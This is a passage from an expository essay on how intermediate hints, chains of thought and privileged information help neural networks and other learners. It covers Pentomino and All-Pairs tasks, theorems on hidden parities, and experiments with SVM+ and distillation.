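Hints still reduced the number of examples needed. With 80,000 images, the hinted network's error was about a hundredth of what Ramapuram and Webb achieved without hints. This may be partly because hints divide the task into parts with far fewer possible inputs. There are about 21 billion different Pentomino images but only 80 pictures of a shape in a block, so each picture appears around 1,500 times in a set of 40,000 images.

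*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) gives some support for this explanation. Its networks had about 12,000 parameters and were trained to compute the last digit of a × b + c × d. A single network learned the whole calculation when it had enough examples and suitable constraints on its parameters. With only 160 examples, a chain of specialist networks, each trained on one step, did better than the single network, which did not learn the general rule even when given intermediate answers for those examples. The specialists did better because a small number of examples covers a larger share of the possible inputs to one step than to the whole calculation. Some of them had only memorised those inputs. In one run, the chain was right 97% of the time when the adding specialist had been trained on the pair of numbers it had to add, and 10% of the time when it hadn't.

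### Learning features or keeping random ones

A more recent explanation of success on such tasks concerns how far a network changes its internal features during training. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, call this "learning richness" and control it with a single number, γ, in a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = (1 / (γ√d)) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

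Here x is the input, a list of numbers whose length grows with d. Each φ(wᵢ · x) is a feature, the response of one hidden unit, and aᵢ is its weight in the output. If γ is tiny, small changes in the features make a large difference to the output, so the network can fit its answers while its features stay almost as random as at the start. A larger γ forces the features to change more.

Tong and Pehlevan show what useful features look like with a solution built by hand. Add up the numbers that describe each of two objects, call the totals s₁ and s₂, and compute

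|s₁ + s₂| − ρ|s₁ − s₂|

A positive result means "same". For identical objects the second term is zero, so the answer is always right. For different objects the second term usually outweighs the first if ρ is large, and with ρ = 10 the answer is right about 94% of the time. Networks with a high γ developed units that add and subtract the two objects in this way. On a simple version of the task, these networks got over 90% of new cases right after training on only three different objects, while networks whose features barely changed often needed hundreds or thousands.

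The same pattern appeared with pentominoes. Networks with richer learning needed fewer training shapes and could judge whether two shapes matched even when they had seen neither before. Tong and Pehlevan conclude that sufficient richness makes a curriculum unnecessary. Their task was easier than Gülçehre and Bengio's in some ways, with two shapes instead of three, no changes of size, and images of 14 × 14 pixels in the standard version. But it was also harder in one way, because Gülçehre and Bengio tested their networks on familiar kinds of shape. The study therefore can't establish that a lack of richness caused the original failure. The richest networks also did worst when the task was to match photographs by category, so more richness isn't always better.

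### All-Pairs, a harder successor

After the Pentomino task was solved, Ramapuram and Webb proposed a harder one called All-Pairs. Each image contains an even number of symbols, such as circles, crosses and angles, and the task is to decide whether they can all be sorted into matching pairs. In the version with eight symbols of four kinds, standard image networks averaged between 51 and 81% correct, and a design that compares objects two at a time averaged 87%. No run of any of these networks exceeded 92%, even after training on 100 million images. An expert human made one mistake in 100 images, taking 8 to 9 seconds per image.

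Again, each half of the task was easy on its own. A simple network learned to tell all 18 symbols apart, and another solved the pairing when given a count of each symbol. So Ramapuram and Webb designed a network, TypeNet, that adds up how strongly each of its learned patterns appears across the whole image, which comes close to counting symbols. TypeNet solved the eight-symbol version every time, with no intermediate targets. But they had arrived at the design by thinking about All-Pairs, so they had built some of their understanding of the task into the network's structure instead of supplying it through hints.

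That was not enough for fourteen symbols of seven kinds. The best network reached 98%, and its remaining mistakes were systematic. One network, for example, accepted some images with an unpaired θ and an unpaired φ, as if they were the same symbol. Ramapuram and Webb report no runs with hints on All-Pairs, so we can't tell from their results whether naming the symbols would have been enough.

### Who needs the hints?

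Gülçehre and Bengio remark in a footnote that people seem able to do the task without first being taught the kinds of pentomino. They did not test this, but related evidence supports it. Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*, found that people learned the rules behind sets of artificial images from a handful of examples, while computer programs still did much worse after thousands.

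The network needed hints to learn a concept that people pick up unaided, but as Gülçehre and Bengio point out, people bring a great deal of earlier learning about shape. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily count against using the task as a model of human culture. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* makes the same argument about the images used by Fleuret and colleagues. Small networks had failed to learn "same or different" from a million of these images, but a larger network learned it from 28,000 after earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had sorted into categories. Adults have had a lifetime of visual experience, so their quick success doesn't show how hard the concept would be for a person starting from nothing, or how much of that experience involved other people.

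The Pentomino results therefore show that whether a concept needs hints depends on the learner. The 2013 networks needed them, given their training methods, the number of images and the time allowed. The 2018 network learned the task without hints, though it needed more examples than a hinted network to reach the same accuracy. Bengio's claim could still be true, because people can't replace their own learning method as easily as researchers replace an optimiser. Depending on how good the brain's method is, a person might be unable to find alone an abstraction that some artificial network finds easily.

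Only a mathematical proof can show that a whole class of learners needs intermediate targets, because a new technique may succeed where earlier ones failed. Researchers have such a proof for some tasks.

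## Hidden parities: where intermediate answers provably make learning feasible

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant precisely defined what it means to learn from examples. A learner succeeds if it very probably finds a rule that is very nearly right in a feasible amount of time. "Feasible" means that the time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube, rather than doubling with every extra input. Valiant also gave strong evidence that no method can learn every concept that a small logic circuit can compute. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) gets around this limit by having a teacher divide the concept into simpler subconcepts and devote a lesson to each.

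### One subconcept per lesson

A logic circuit works in simple steps, each joining two yes/no facts with "and" or "or". Rivest and Sloan's example is a simplified version of the US tax rules on who counts as a taxpayer's dependant. The taxpayer must provide more than half of the person's support, and the person must not have filed a joint tax return. The person must also either be the taxpayer's child or parent and have an income under $1,900, or be the taxpayer's child and be under 19 or in college.

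A learner who sees only people marked "dependant" or "not a dependant" has to work all of this out at once. The teacher spreads it over seven lessons. One lesson covers "child or parent", another "under 19 or in college", and a later one joins "child" to what the learner now knows about age and college. Each new subconcept combines just two things the learner already has.

In each lesson, the learner lists every combination of two known items and crosses out those that conflict with the examples. This list stays short even for large concepts. With 100 yes/no facts about each person and a concept of 50 steps, the last lesson starts with about 88,000 combinations, whereas a table with the right answer for every possible person would need about 10³⁰ rows.

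The teacher never goes back to an earlier subconcept, so a small mistake in an early lesson could spoil all the later ones. To guard against this, the learner keeps every candidate rule that survives a lesson, and in later lessons it uses only the examples on which all the survivors agree. The true rule is always among the survivors, so whenever they all agree, they are right.

The finished program follows the same policy. It answers "yes" or "no" when its candidates agree and "I don't know" when they disagree, which very probably happens rarely. A taxpayer's orphaned great-great-great-granddaughter might be one of these rare cases. The program can also identify which subconcept caused the doubt, so the learner can ask for more help with it.

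Rivest and Sloan drew the examples in each lesson at random from the same population rather than letting the teacher choose helpful ones, so the whole benefit comes from the intermediate targets and their order. They also considered giving the learner the answer to every subconcept with every example. This makes the learning problem easy, but they found it unsatisfying because it takes so much extra help. The later proofs about neural networks mostly rely on this more generous help.

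### Nearly right is no better than a guess

Those proofs use a puzzle about odd and even numbers. The input is a string of d bits, each randomly 0 or 1. Someone has secretly chosen k of the positions, and the learner has to say whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. This answer is called the parity of the hidden subset. The learner sees many strings with their answers but is never told which positions were chosen.

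Take strings of 8 bits, with positions 2, 3, 5 and 8 as the hidden subset, and the string 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 1. The relevant bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is "odd". A teacher can split the work into pairs:

| Step | What it combines | Values | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pair | Positions 2 and 3 | 1 and 0 | odd |
| Right pair | Positions 5 and 8 | 1 and 1 | even |
| Final answer | Left pair and right pair | odd and even | odd |

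The steps form a tree, with the bits at the bottom and the final answer at the top. An unaided learner sees only the string and the final answer, "odd", while a learner with hints also sees the answers for the two pairs.

Suppose the unaided learner has three of the four positions right and guesses 2, 3, 5 and 7. Its answer is correct whenever bits 7 and 8 are equal, which is half the time, no better than random guessing. Every wrong subset, including one that only leaves out position 8, gives the same answer as the right subset on exactly 128 of the 256 possible strings, so the learner can't tell from its accuracy that it is getting closer.

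Gradient descent suffers badly from this, because it relies on small improvements. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain why with the help of an earlier theorem. The parities of different subsets are completely uncorrelated, like directions at right angles to one another. An arrow of fixed length can't lean strongly towards many such directions at once. In the same way, the gradient can't carry much information about most of the possible subsets. If N is the number of possible subsets and F measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters, then

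variance of the gradient ≤ F² / N

where the variance measures how much the gradient depends on which subset is the hidden one. With 8 bits and a subset of 4, N is only 70. With 32 bits and a subset of 16, it is about 601 million, so the useful part of the gradient is typically no more than about 1/24,500 of F. With 64 bits and a subset of 32, it is less than a billionth. The slope is then practically the same whatever the right answer is.

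A hint about a single pair makes the search far smaller. There are only 496 pairs among 32 positions, and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so 20 examples almost always leave only the right pair. The tree for a subset of 16 contains 15 answers, and a learner could find them all by checking fewer than 16,000 pairs in total.

Hints also give gradient descent a slope to follow. Kim and Suzuki write the bits as +1 and −1, so that the parity of two bits is their product. Multiplying a hint by the two bits it came from then gives 1 in every example. For any other pair, the results average close to zero, typically within about 0.003 with 100,000 examples, so the right pair stands out.

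### The theorems and their conditions

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves this contrast for hidden subsets that contain half of the bits. It studies a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. After reading the string, the network has to produce the answers in the tree one by one, ending with the final answer. During training it sees the correct earlier answers even if its own were wrong, but later it has to rely on its own.

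With hints, a wide enough network of this kind learns the parity to any desired accuracy, and the number of training steps it needs grows only as a fixed power of d. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps, so 15 steps that each fail once in a thousand cases give a final error of at most 1.5%.

Without hints, the error stays close to 50% for almost every hidden subset unless the number of gradient steps grows exponentially with d. This half of the theorem assumes that the learner receives gradients averaged over all possible strings, with tiny errors. Kim and Suzuki point out that the proof works only if an opponent chooses these errors in the worst possible way. The theorem also doesn't cover the usual practice of computing each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Wies and colleagues note that with small batches and specially designed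 starting parameters, networks can learn parities efficiently.

Their more general theorem shows that any concept a computer can work out in a feasible time becomes learnable if the hints include the output of every gate in the circuit that computes it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these concepts can't be learned by any feasible method without hints. This is because a good code is easy to apply with the key, but a learner that could predict the code's output from examples alone would have broken it. A better optimiser allowed networks to learn to match pentominoes without hints, but it can't overcome this barrier.

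Kim and Suzuki proved similar results for a small transformer, the design behind today's language models. With hints, it can learn any hidden parity in a single, very large training step, given somewhat more than d² examples. But they built part of the solution into the network. A fixed layer turns two values into their parity, so the network only has to learn which two values to look at in each step of the calculation.

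The negative result for the unaided learner also extends from an average over all strings to a limited set of examples. The extended result is strong if the number of examples grows exponentially with d, and much weaker otherwise. With about d¹⁵ examples, for instance, it only rules out learning in fewer than about d steps. This weakness comes from the method of proof, so an unaided network may well need far more steps than the theorem guarantees.

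### What happened in the experiments

Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on strings of 8 to 256 bits. They counted the task as learned when accuracy on new strings passed 60%. This threshold is low, but the networks usually jumped above 95% soon after passing it, as one would expect in a task with no partial credit.

The gap between training with and without hints quickly became large as the strings grew longer. At 32 bits, the network learned the task easily with hints and learned nothing without them. The run without hints is reported as lasting more than two million training steps, but a footnote gives that number for 18 bits, so the length of the 32-bit run is uncertain. The experiment supports the theorem in a more realistic setting, since the transformer is much stronger than the recurrent network in the proof.

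Kim and Suzuki used strings of 64 bits with hidden subsets of 8, 16 or 32 bits, and gave every network the same 100,000 strings. With the 32-bit subset, the network trained only on final answers stopped improving almost at once, and adding layers didn't help. A network that received hints, and the correct earlier answers during training, solved the task.

Another network received hints correcting each intermediate answer, but during training it had to build on its own answers. It improved on the early steps but never did better than chance on the final answer, because errors at the bottom of the tree made everything above them useless. It succeeded once the researchers added a check that switched off each level of the tree until the level below was producing informative answers. In this task, the learner needed to master the steps in order as well as receive hints.

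### The examples already contain the answer

Even without hints, a learner can get enough information from a small number of examples. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets, so 40 examples are enough to narrow 601 million subsets of 32 bits to the correct one, with less than one chance in a thousand that a wrong subset also remains. The hard part is finding the correct subset. Checking a million subsets per second would take about ten minutes for 32 bits, but some 58,000 years for 64 bits.

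However, Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve a set of linear equations, is much faster. If two strings differ only in position 5 and have different answers, position 5 must belong to the subset. Random strings rarely differ in just one position, but Gaussian elimination combines several strings and their answers until only one position is left. Kim and Suzuki note that it finds a hidden parity from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, in about d³ steps. For 64 bits, d³ is about 262,000.

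Gaussian elimination succeeds because it compares examples. A network trained by gradient descent processes each example separately and then averages the corrections, which loses almost everything the comparison would reveal. For this task, then, hints mainly make up for a weakness in the learning method, and a learner that uses a different method, such as Gaussian elimination, doesn't need them.

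If some of the answers are wrong, however, Gaussian elimination spreads the errors through all its later steps and fails. The answers still contain enough information to identify the right subset, since it fits more of them than any other. But researchers believe, though they have not proved, that no feasible method can solve this noisy version in general. Noisy hidden parity is therefore a plausible example of a concept that no feasible learner finds without help.

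### How many examples hints save

Hints can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs, a separate benefit from making the search feasible. Recent work on this uses chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes, or is trained on, before its final answer. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, compare learning with and without these steps to learning mathematics from a master. One student sees only the finished proofs, while another also sees the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to them.

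In one theoretical model, a rule produces a chain one step at a time, each from everything before it. If a learner sees only the last step, the number of examples it needs may stay constant, grow in proportion to the length of the chain, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the family of possible rules. If it sees the whole chain, the number doesn't depend on the length. The result requires that the family of rules is not too flexible, and it leaves open how long the learner would have to compute.

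Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much a chain of thought is worth. Suppose a wrong rule gives the wrong answer in only 1% of cases. A learner that sees just the answers may need hundreds of examples to reject it. But if the wrong rule also goes through different steps in 30% of cases, a learner that sees the steps will usually notice within a few examples. For a finite list of H possible rules, the number of examples that guarantees an error of at most ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, is

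m = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / I

where I is the information in one chain of thought. It is the negative logarithm of the chance that a wrong rule matches the right one in both steps and answer, taken for the wrong rule that is hardest to tell apart. Without the steps, ε takes the place of I. In the example, I is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, while ε is 0.01, so seeing the steps makes each example about 36 times as valuable.

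The gain from seeing intermediate answers varies greatly between tasks. In one of their simulations, the learner had to identify a simple machine that moves between a few states as it reads a string, then accepts or rejects it. Seeing the states for strings of ten symbols made each example worth about 600 ordinary ones. In another simulation, with repeated yes/no decisions based on weighted sums, the gain was only five- or sixfold.

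Chains of thought can also mislead. If the learner can represent rules that give the right answers but none that reproduces the teacher's steps, trying to imitate the steps may be worse than ignoring them. Similarly, a pupil who can do a calculation one way may get nowhere by trying to copy a method that is beyond them.

For hidden parities, intermediate answers reduce the search much more than they reduce the number of examples needed. Identifying one subset among 601 million takes at least 30 yes/no answers, so a learner given only final answers needs at least 30 examples. The tree gives 15 answers per example, but the eight at the bottom determine the rest, so the learner still needs at least four examples, about an eightfold reduction at best. The search shrinks from hundreds of millions of subsets to a few thousand pairs, and the difference grows exponentially with the length of the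 string.

### When two correct teachers are worse than one

The theorems so far assume that every explanation follows the same method. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) studied explanations from several sources that always agree on the answer but reach it by different steps. They found that two such sources can make learning infeasible again, even though the learner would succeed with either one alone.

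The proof relies on codes, but the idea can be illustrated with two loan officers who always reach the same verdict. One approves an application if it passes every check on a list. The other uses a different list, of signs that a borrower is reliable, and approves if at least one is present. A trainee could learn the job from either officer's notes on all kinds of applications.

But suppose the officer with the checks writes up only approvals, and the officer with the signs writes up only rejections. Every note on an approval reads "pass, pass, pass", and every note on a rejection reads "absent, absent, absent". All the notes are correct, and the trainee knows who wrote each one, yet the trainee learns nothing from them beyond the verdict. If the verdicts alone are too hard to learn from, adding the notes doesn't help. Joshi and colleagues proved that this can happen under either of two standard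 assumptions of cryptography.

If the trainee could tell from a new application which officer would have handled it, they could use that officer's method to reach the right verdict. In this example, though, identifying the officer is as hard as predicting the verdict. The trainee can apply both methods, and one of the results will be right, but they can't tell which.

Random assignment of cases avoids this bias, but it can make learning infeasible again if the notes are unsigned and come from a slowly growing number of officers. A small set of notes from any one officer would have been enough. More notes don't help unless someone sorts them by author.

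Joshi and colleagues also describe a remedy that lets the learner choose what to ask. The learner starts with a large set of cases and their answers, but no explanations. In each round it picks a small batch, and a single source explains every case in it. The learner finds a rule that fits, then concentrates the next batch on cases that its earlier rules get wrong. At the end it combines all the rules into one, a technique called boosting.

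The method still works if the source of the explanations changes from round to round. Within a batch, all the explanations follow the same approach, and no source can avoid the cases where its explanation would be informative. As the learner aims for higher accuracy, the number of explanations per round stays the same and the number of rounds grows only slowly. The learner also needs more cases with plain answers, but these are usually easier to get than explanations.

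For human teaching, this suggests that it matters who explains which cases, and that a pupil who asks about their own mistakes may gain more than one who collects correct explanations from many people. It doesn't show that ordinary pupils often run into this difficulty. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case results are often criticized for not reflecting how hard learning is in practice.

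### Withdrawing the hints in stages

A network that learns with a chain of thought normally has to write out the steps whenever it answers. People often start that way too, but later stop needing the steps. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, compare this to learning to drive, where a beginner thinks about each pedal and turn of the wheel but an experienced driver no longer has to.

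They proved that a simplified transformer can make the same transition for hidden parities, with running answers as its hints. For positions 2, 3, 5 and 8 of the string in the table, the running answer is odd after positions 2 and 3, even after position 5 and odd after position 8. The network first learns to write out all four answers. The researchers then remove the earliest one, so the network has to produce the next directly from the string, and they repeat this until only the final answer is left.

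At each stage, the network has to add just one position to those it has already found. By the end, it computes the whole parity in one step. As in Kim and Suzuki's work, a fixed part of the network distinguishes odd from even, so training only has to find the right positions.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, removed the hints one level of the tree at a time. Learning a subset of 16 bits then takes only four stages, because each level has half as many answers as the one below. They tested this on strings of 30 bits, which have about 145 million possible subsets of 16. The error jumped each time they removed a level of hints, then quickly fell again, and the final network answered every test string correctly without writing out any steps. Each of its four layers now computed one level of the tree. The researchers had designed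 the layers to fit this tree, so the network didn't learn that arrangement by itself.

These results show that a network can keep the ability after the help ends. They also rule out lack of capacity as the reason the unaided network fails.

The order of the stages may not matter much. In one experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 25-bit strings with a hidden subset of 12 bits. They made 10% of the answers wrong, so Gaussian elimination would not have worked, and they supplied any hints as extra inputs. The network failed without hints and succeeded when the hints were withdrawn in stages. It also succeeded when trained on a random mixture of all the stages at once, so it apparently needed some examples with many hints and some with few, in any order.

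Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers to keep a running total that starts again from zero after a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. Networks that wrote out each total coped well with unusual inputs. Networks that had learned to skip these steps often did well on familiar kinds of input, but were much less likely to cope with unusual ones. The researchers suspect that these networks had found shortcuts that work only for typical inputs.

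### Tasks built to be hard

Researchers chose hidden parities because they are an extreme case, in which a learner who has found 15 of the 16 positions scores no better than one who has found none. With many human concepts, partial understanding seems to bring partial success, so learners can improve gradually. A child who thinks mammals are furry animals with four legs will be wrong about whales and bats but right about most of the mammals they meet, and each mistake can lead to a slightly better idea.

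An unaided person also has more freedom than the learners in these theorems, who can't choose which strings they see. Someone who can choose needs only 33 tries to find a hidden subset of 32 bits. They test one string, then flip each bit in turn and see whether the answer changes. Many situations don't allow this, since nobody can change a single feature of an animal to see whether it is still a mammal. But people can often experiment, and may then easily find a concept that is infeasible to learn by watching.

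The theorems also assume more help than most human teachers give. Wies and colleagues supply the correct answer to every step in every example, and they leave open whether a small, fixed number of hints could give a similar advantage. In Bengio's example, an adult only says "mammal" occasionally. Rivest and Sloan's lessons are closer to school teaching, but their teacher has to know how to divide the concept into steps that each combine only two known items.

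Wies and colleagues also say that it is still unclear which tasks networks can learn from final answers alone and which have to be broken down. Even less is known about human concepts. The theorems establish that some concepts are easy to use and to teach step by step but infeasible to learn alone, as Bengio's argument requires. Nobody has proved that "mammal" or "Riemann integral" is one of them.

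## Privileged information, hints to hidden layers and algorithm traces

In the theorems about hidden parities, the teacher supplies the right answer to every step. Human teachers more often just comment on an example, as when a pathologist remarks that abnormal cells on a biopsy slide are crowding out normal ones. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, brought such comments into machine learning theory and called the approach "learning using privileged information".

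### A comment on every example

An ordinary learner trains on pairs (x, y), where x might be a biopsy image and y the verdict, cancer or no cancer. With privileged information, the learner trains on triples (x, x*, y), where x* might be a pathologist's report on the image. The learner has the report only during training and must classify new images without one.

In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) also give the example of predicting how a patient will be doing three weeks after surgery, where x is what doctors know beforehand and x* includes complications during the operation. Nobody could have inferred those complications from the earlier records, whereas the pathologist wrote the report from the same image the learner sees. If the comment comes entirely from x, as the report does, a rule based on comments can't be more accurate than the best rule based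 on x. The comment can only help the learner find that rule from fewer examples or with less searching.

### How hard is each example?

Vapnik and Vashist's method, SVM+, extends the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary and tries to keep every example a set distance away from it. Real classes overlap, so the SVM lets each example fall short of that distance by an amount called its slack, ξ. It solves the following problem:

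minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The numbers w and b fix the boundary, y is +1 or −1, and C sets how heavily slack is penalized. Slack measures how hard an example is. If w · x + b is 0.3 for an example whose y is +1, the example is on the correct side but too close to the boundary, and its slack is 0.7. If the value is −0.5, the example is on the wrong side and its slack is 1.5.

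Garg (2013), in *COS 511*, notes from a lecture by Vapnik, explains why this makes learning slow. With 50 features and 1,000 examples, an SVM has to estimate 50 numbers for the boundary and another 1,000 for the slacks. If an all-knowing teacher supplied the slacks for the best possible boundary, only the first 50 would be left. Suppose the learner's error may exceed that of the best rule by at most ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of examples that theory requires is

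without the slacks: m ≈ h/ε²  with the slacks: m ≈ h/ε

where h measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. The saving is a factor of 1/ε, so it is a hundredfold if ε is one percentage point. Vapnik and Izmailov's own comparison is 100,000 examples against 320.

No human teacher knows the slacks, so SVM+ estimates them from the comments:

ξᵢ = w* · x*ᵢ + b*

If each comment is coded as 21 numbers, this formula has 22 unknowns, which replace the 1,000 separate slacks. The learner fits the formula and the boundary together, then keeps only the boundary.

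The full speed-up is guaranteed only for the all-knowing teacher. With real comments, the learner also has to find a good formula for the slacks, which in standard situations again takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. Vapnik and Izmailov guess that a skilled teacher can choose comments that make this faster. The proof also makes the strong assumption that its ideal teacher knows the best boundary before working out how far each example falls short of it.

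### Poetic descriptions of fives and eights

The best-known test used handwritten 5s and 8s, shrunk to blurry images of 10 × 10 pixels. The privileged information was poetic descriptions by N. Pavlovitch. The researchers turned each description into 21 scores for qualities like tilting to the right, stability, aggressiveness and "two-part-ness", according to *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012). A second set of descriptions treated the digits as people. In *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher*, Vapnik quotes one that calls a digit "a sportsman or a warrior" and guesses its age at 40. The researchers coded these as 31 scores, including how masculine, hot or upward-seeking the digit was.

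SVM+ made fewer errors on new digits than an SVM trained on the images alone. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, repeated the experiment 100 times and got similar error rates. But they point out that the original design was idealised, because it set aside so many labelled digits for tuning that the settings were close to perfect. In practice, someone with that many would use more of them for training.

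Some of the scores are close to plain descriptions of shape, which may help explain the result. An 8 has two similar loops, so a score for "two-part-ness" may help distinguish it from a 5. Pavlovitch could presumably also read the digits, and may have described a clear 8 differently from a doubtful one.

Lapin and colleagues proved that an ordinary SVM can find any boundary that SVM+ finds, if each training example has a suitable weight, which sets the penalty for an error on that example. So a single number per example could replace everything a rich comment contributes to the final rule. But SVM+ can't reproduce some useful weightings, whatever comments it is given.

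They also showed that a program can find useful weights without a teacher. Their program chose weights for one set of examples by checking the resulting boundary on a second set. In a test on spam email, this improved accuracy about as much as doubling the training data for an ordinary SVM.

Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, similarly interpret methods that use privileged information as learning which objects are easy to classify and which are hard. They found that written attributes, image tags and boxes drawn around objects could improve the classification of photographs.

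The gains vary widely between tasks. Vapnik reports 77 comparisons in which the learner had to use amino-acid sequences to tell two families of proteins apart. The privileged information was each protein's three-dimensional structure, which takes much more work to determine than its sequence. SVM+ gave no improvement in 11 comparisons, but in 9 it cut the error at least fivefold, in one case from 22.8% to 2.3%. According to Gavrilov, experts define these families by the proteins' structures, so x* contained the information that the labels were based on.

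### Learning from a teacher's uncertainty

SVM+ works only with support vector machines. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, proposed a method for any kind of learner, called generalised distillation. It has three steps:

1. Train a teacher, which is itself a program, to predict y from the privileged information x*.
2. Soften the teacher's answers, so that each becomes a set of probabilities instead of a flat verdict.
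3. Train a student that sees only x to match both the true answers and the teacher's softened ones.

A number called the temperature, T, controls the softening. Suppose the teacher gives "cancer" a score of 4 and "healthy" a score of 1. At T = 1 these become probabilities of about 95% and 5%. At T = 3 they become 73% and 27%. The student's loss is

L = (1 − λ) L_true + λ L_teacher

where λ sets how closely the student imitates the teacher. The student never has to predict the pathologist's report itself, which Lopez-Paz and colleagues think would often be harder than classifying the image. Vapnik and Izmailov had proposed something closer to intermediate targets. In their method, the student learns to predict a few key features of the teacher's rule from x, and then builds its own rule from them.

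Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested distillation on artificial data with 50 features and only 200 training examples. In one experiment, random noise flipped roughly one label in 22, while x* gave each example's exact position relative to the true boundary. The student got 95% of new cases right, close to the best possible score with that much noise, compared with 88% for a learner without a teacher. The teacher's answers helped by showing which labels to distrust. For an example close to the boundary, the teacher gave a probability near 50%, so a wrong label there had little effect on the student.

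In another experiment, the labels were correct but the features were noisy. The student saw blurred measurements, while the teacher saw clean ones. The teacher was right 90% of the time. The student was right 70% of the time with the teacher's help and 68% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The teacher's extra knowledge was about particular examples, not the rule the student needed. Because the blur was random and unrelated to the clean values, the clean versions of old examples taught the student nothing about how to remove the blur from new ones.

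In a third experiment, which resembles pointing, the teacher saw only the three features that mattered for each example, and these differed from one example to the next. The teacher scored 96%, while the student scored 56% with its help and 55% without. The student could only compute a weighted sum of the 50 features, with fixed weights, so it could not represent a rule whose relevant features kept changing. When the same three features mattered for every example, distillation raised the student's score from 89% to 97%.

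### Gains that disappear with more data or training

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, asked whether these methods really transfer knowledge. They repeated the noisy-label experiment with more examples. The student with a teacher stayed at 95%, while the score of the learner without one rose from 87% with 200 examples to 92% with 500, 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000. So the teacher reduced the number of examples needed, perhaps by as much as nine-tenths, but didn't help the student learn anything it couldn't have learned alone from more examples.

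In another of the original experiments, the teacher saw handwritten digits at full size and the student saw them shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Lopez-Paz and colleagues reported a clear benefit with 300 or 500 images, but Provodin and colleagues found that training had stopped after 50 passes through the images. When they let all the networks continue, the benefit soon disappeared. The comparison had also favoured the student, because its teacher had already trained for 50 passes before the student began its own 50.

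They also examined TRAM, a method in which a network has a shared lower part and two separate outputs. One output receives x* and trains the shared part, while the other learns to predict without x*. The network learned faster than an ordinary one, but it learned just as fast when the researchers replaced all the privileged information with zeros, so the benefit came from the network's design. They cite *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+* (2014), by Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla, which similarly found that randomly generated features did as well as real privileged information. These results show that such experiments need a control with meaningless comments, though they don't prove that the poetic descriptions were useless.

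Finally, Provodin and colleagues tried both methods on four large real-world datasets. The table shows how well each learner predicted new cases. The first two rows use a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the last two give the percentage correct.

| Task | No privileged information | Distillation | TRAM | Teacher that sees x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a shopper buy the item? | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
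| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Is an asteroid hazardous? | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

The privileged information clearly mattered, since the teacher always did better, but the students didn't benefit from it. Provodin and colleagues conclude that no solid evidence shows the approach works in realistic conditions, though they don't claim to have ruled it out.

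However, these tests are not much like learning from a human teacher. In the heart disease test, x* was facts such as age and income, and in the shopping test it was whether the shopper had clicked on the item. Nobody chose these facts to explain anything, and a student that can't work them out from x is in the same position as the student with blurred measurements. The asteroid data also had about 90,000 examples, so a learner without x* had little need to manage with fewer.

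In at least one setting, privileged information provably helps. Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021), in *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models*, considered predictions such as how ill a patient will be in three years, given today's tests. Old records also contain the results from the years in between. Their method learns to predict each year from the one before and then chains the predictions together. With a single test result x₁, the forecast is

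ŷ = β × A₂ × A₁ × x₁

where A₁ and A₂ describe the change from one year to the next, and β links the last test to the outcome. If each change is linear and the noise follows a bell curve of the same size for every measurement, the average error is never higher than that of the best unbiased method that uses only the first test and the outcome. The years in between help the learner to separate lasting trends from chance. There is no gain if the outcome contains no chance element, and if the changes aren't linear, the chained forecast can be systematically wrong. On three real datasets the method was usually better, especially when data were scarce, but sometimes worse.

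### Hints to a hidden layer

In SVM+ the teacher's comments affect only the weight of each example, and in generalised distillation the student sees only the teacher's final answers. Romero and colleagues, including Bengio, went inside the network in *FitNets* (2015). They wanted to train networks that were deeper than their teacher but much thinner, with fewer units in each layer. Such networks were hard to train at the time. The researchers first trained the lower half of the student to reproduce the activity in a middle layer of the teacher, which they called a hint. The student's layer was narrower, so a small extra network r translated between the two. For each image, this stage minimised

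½‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²

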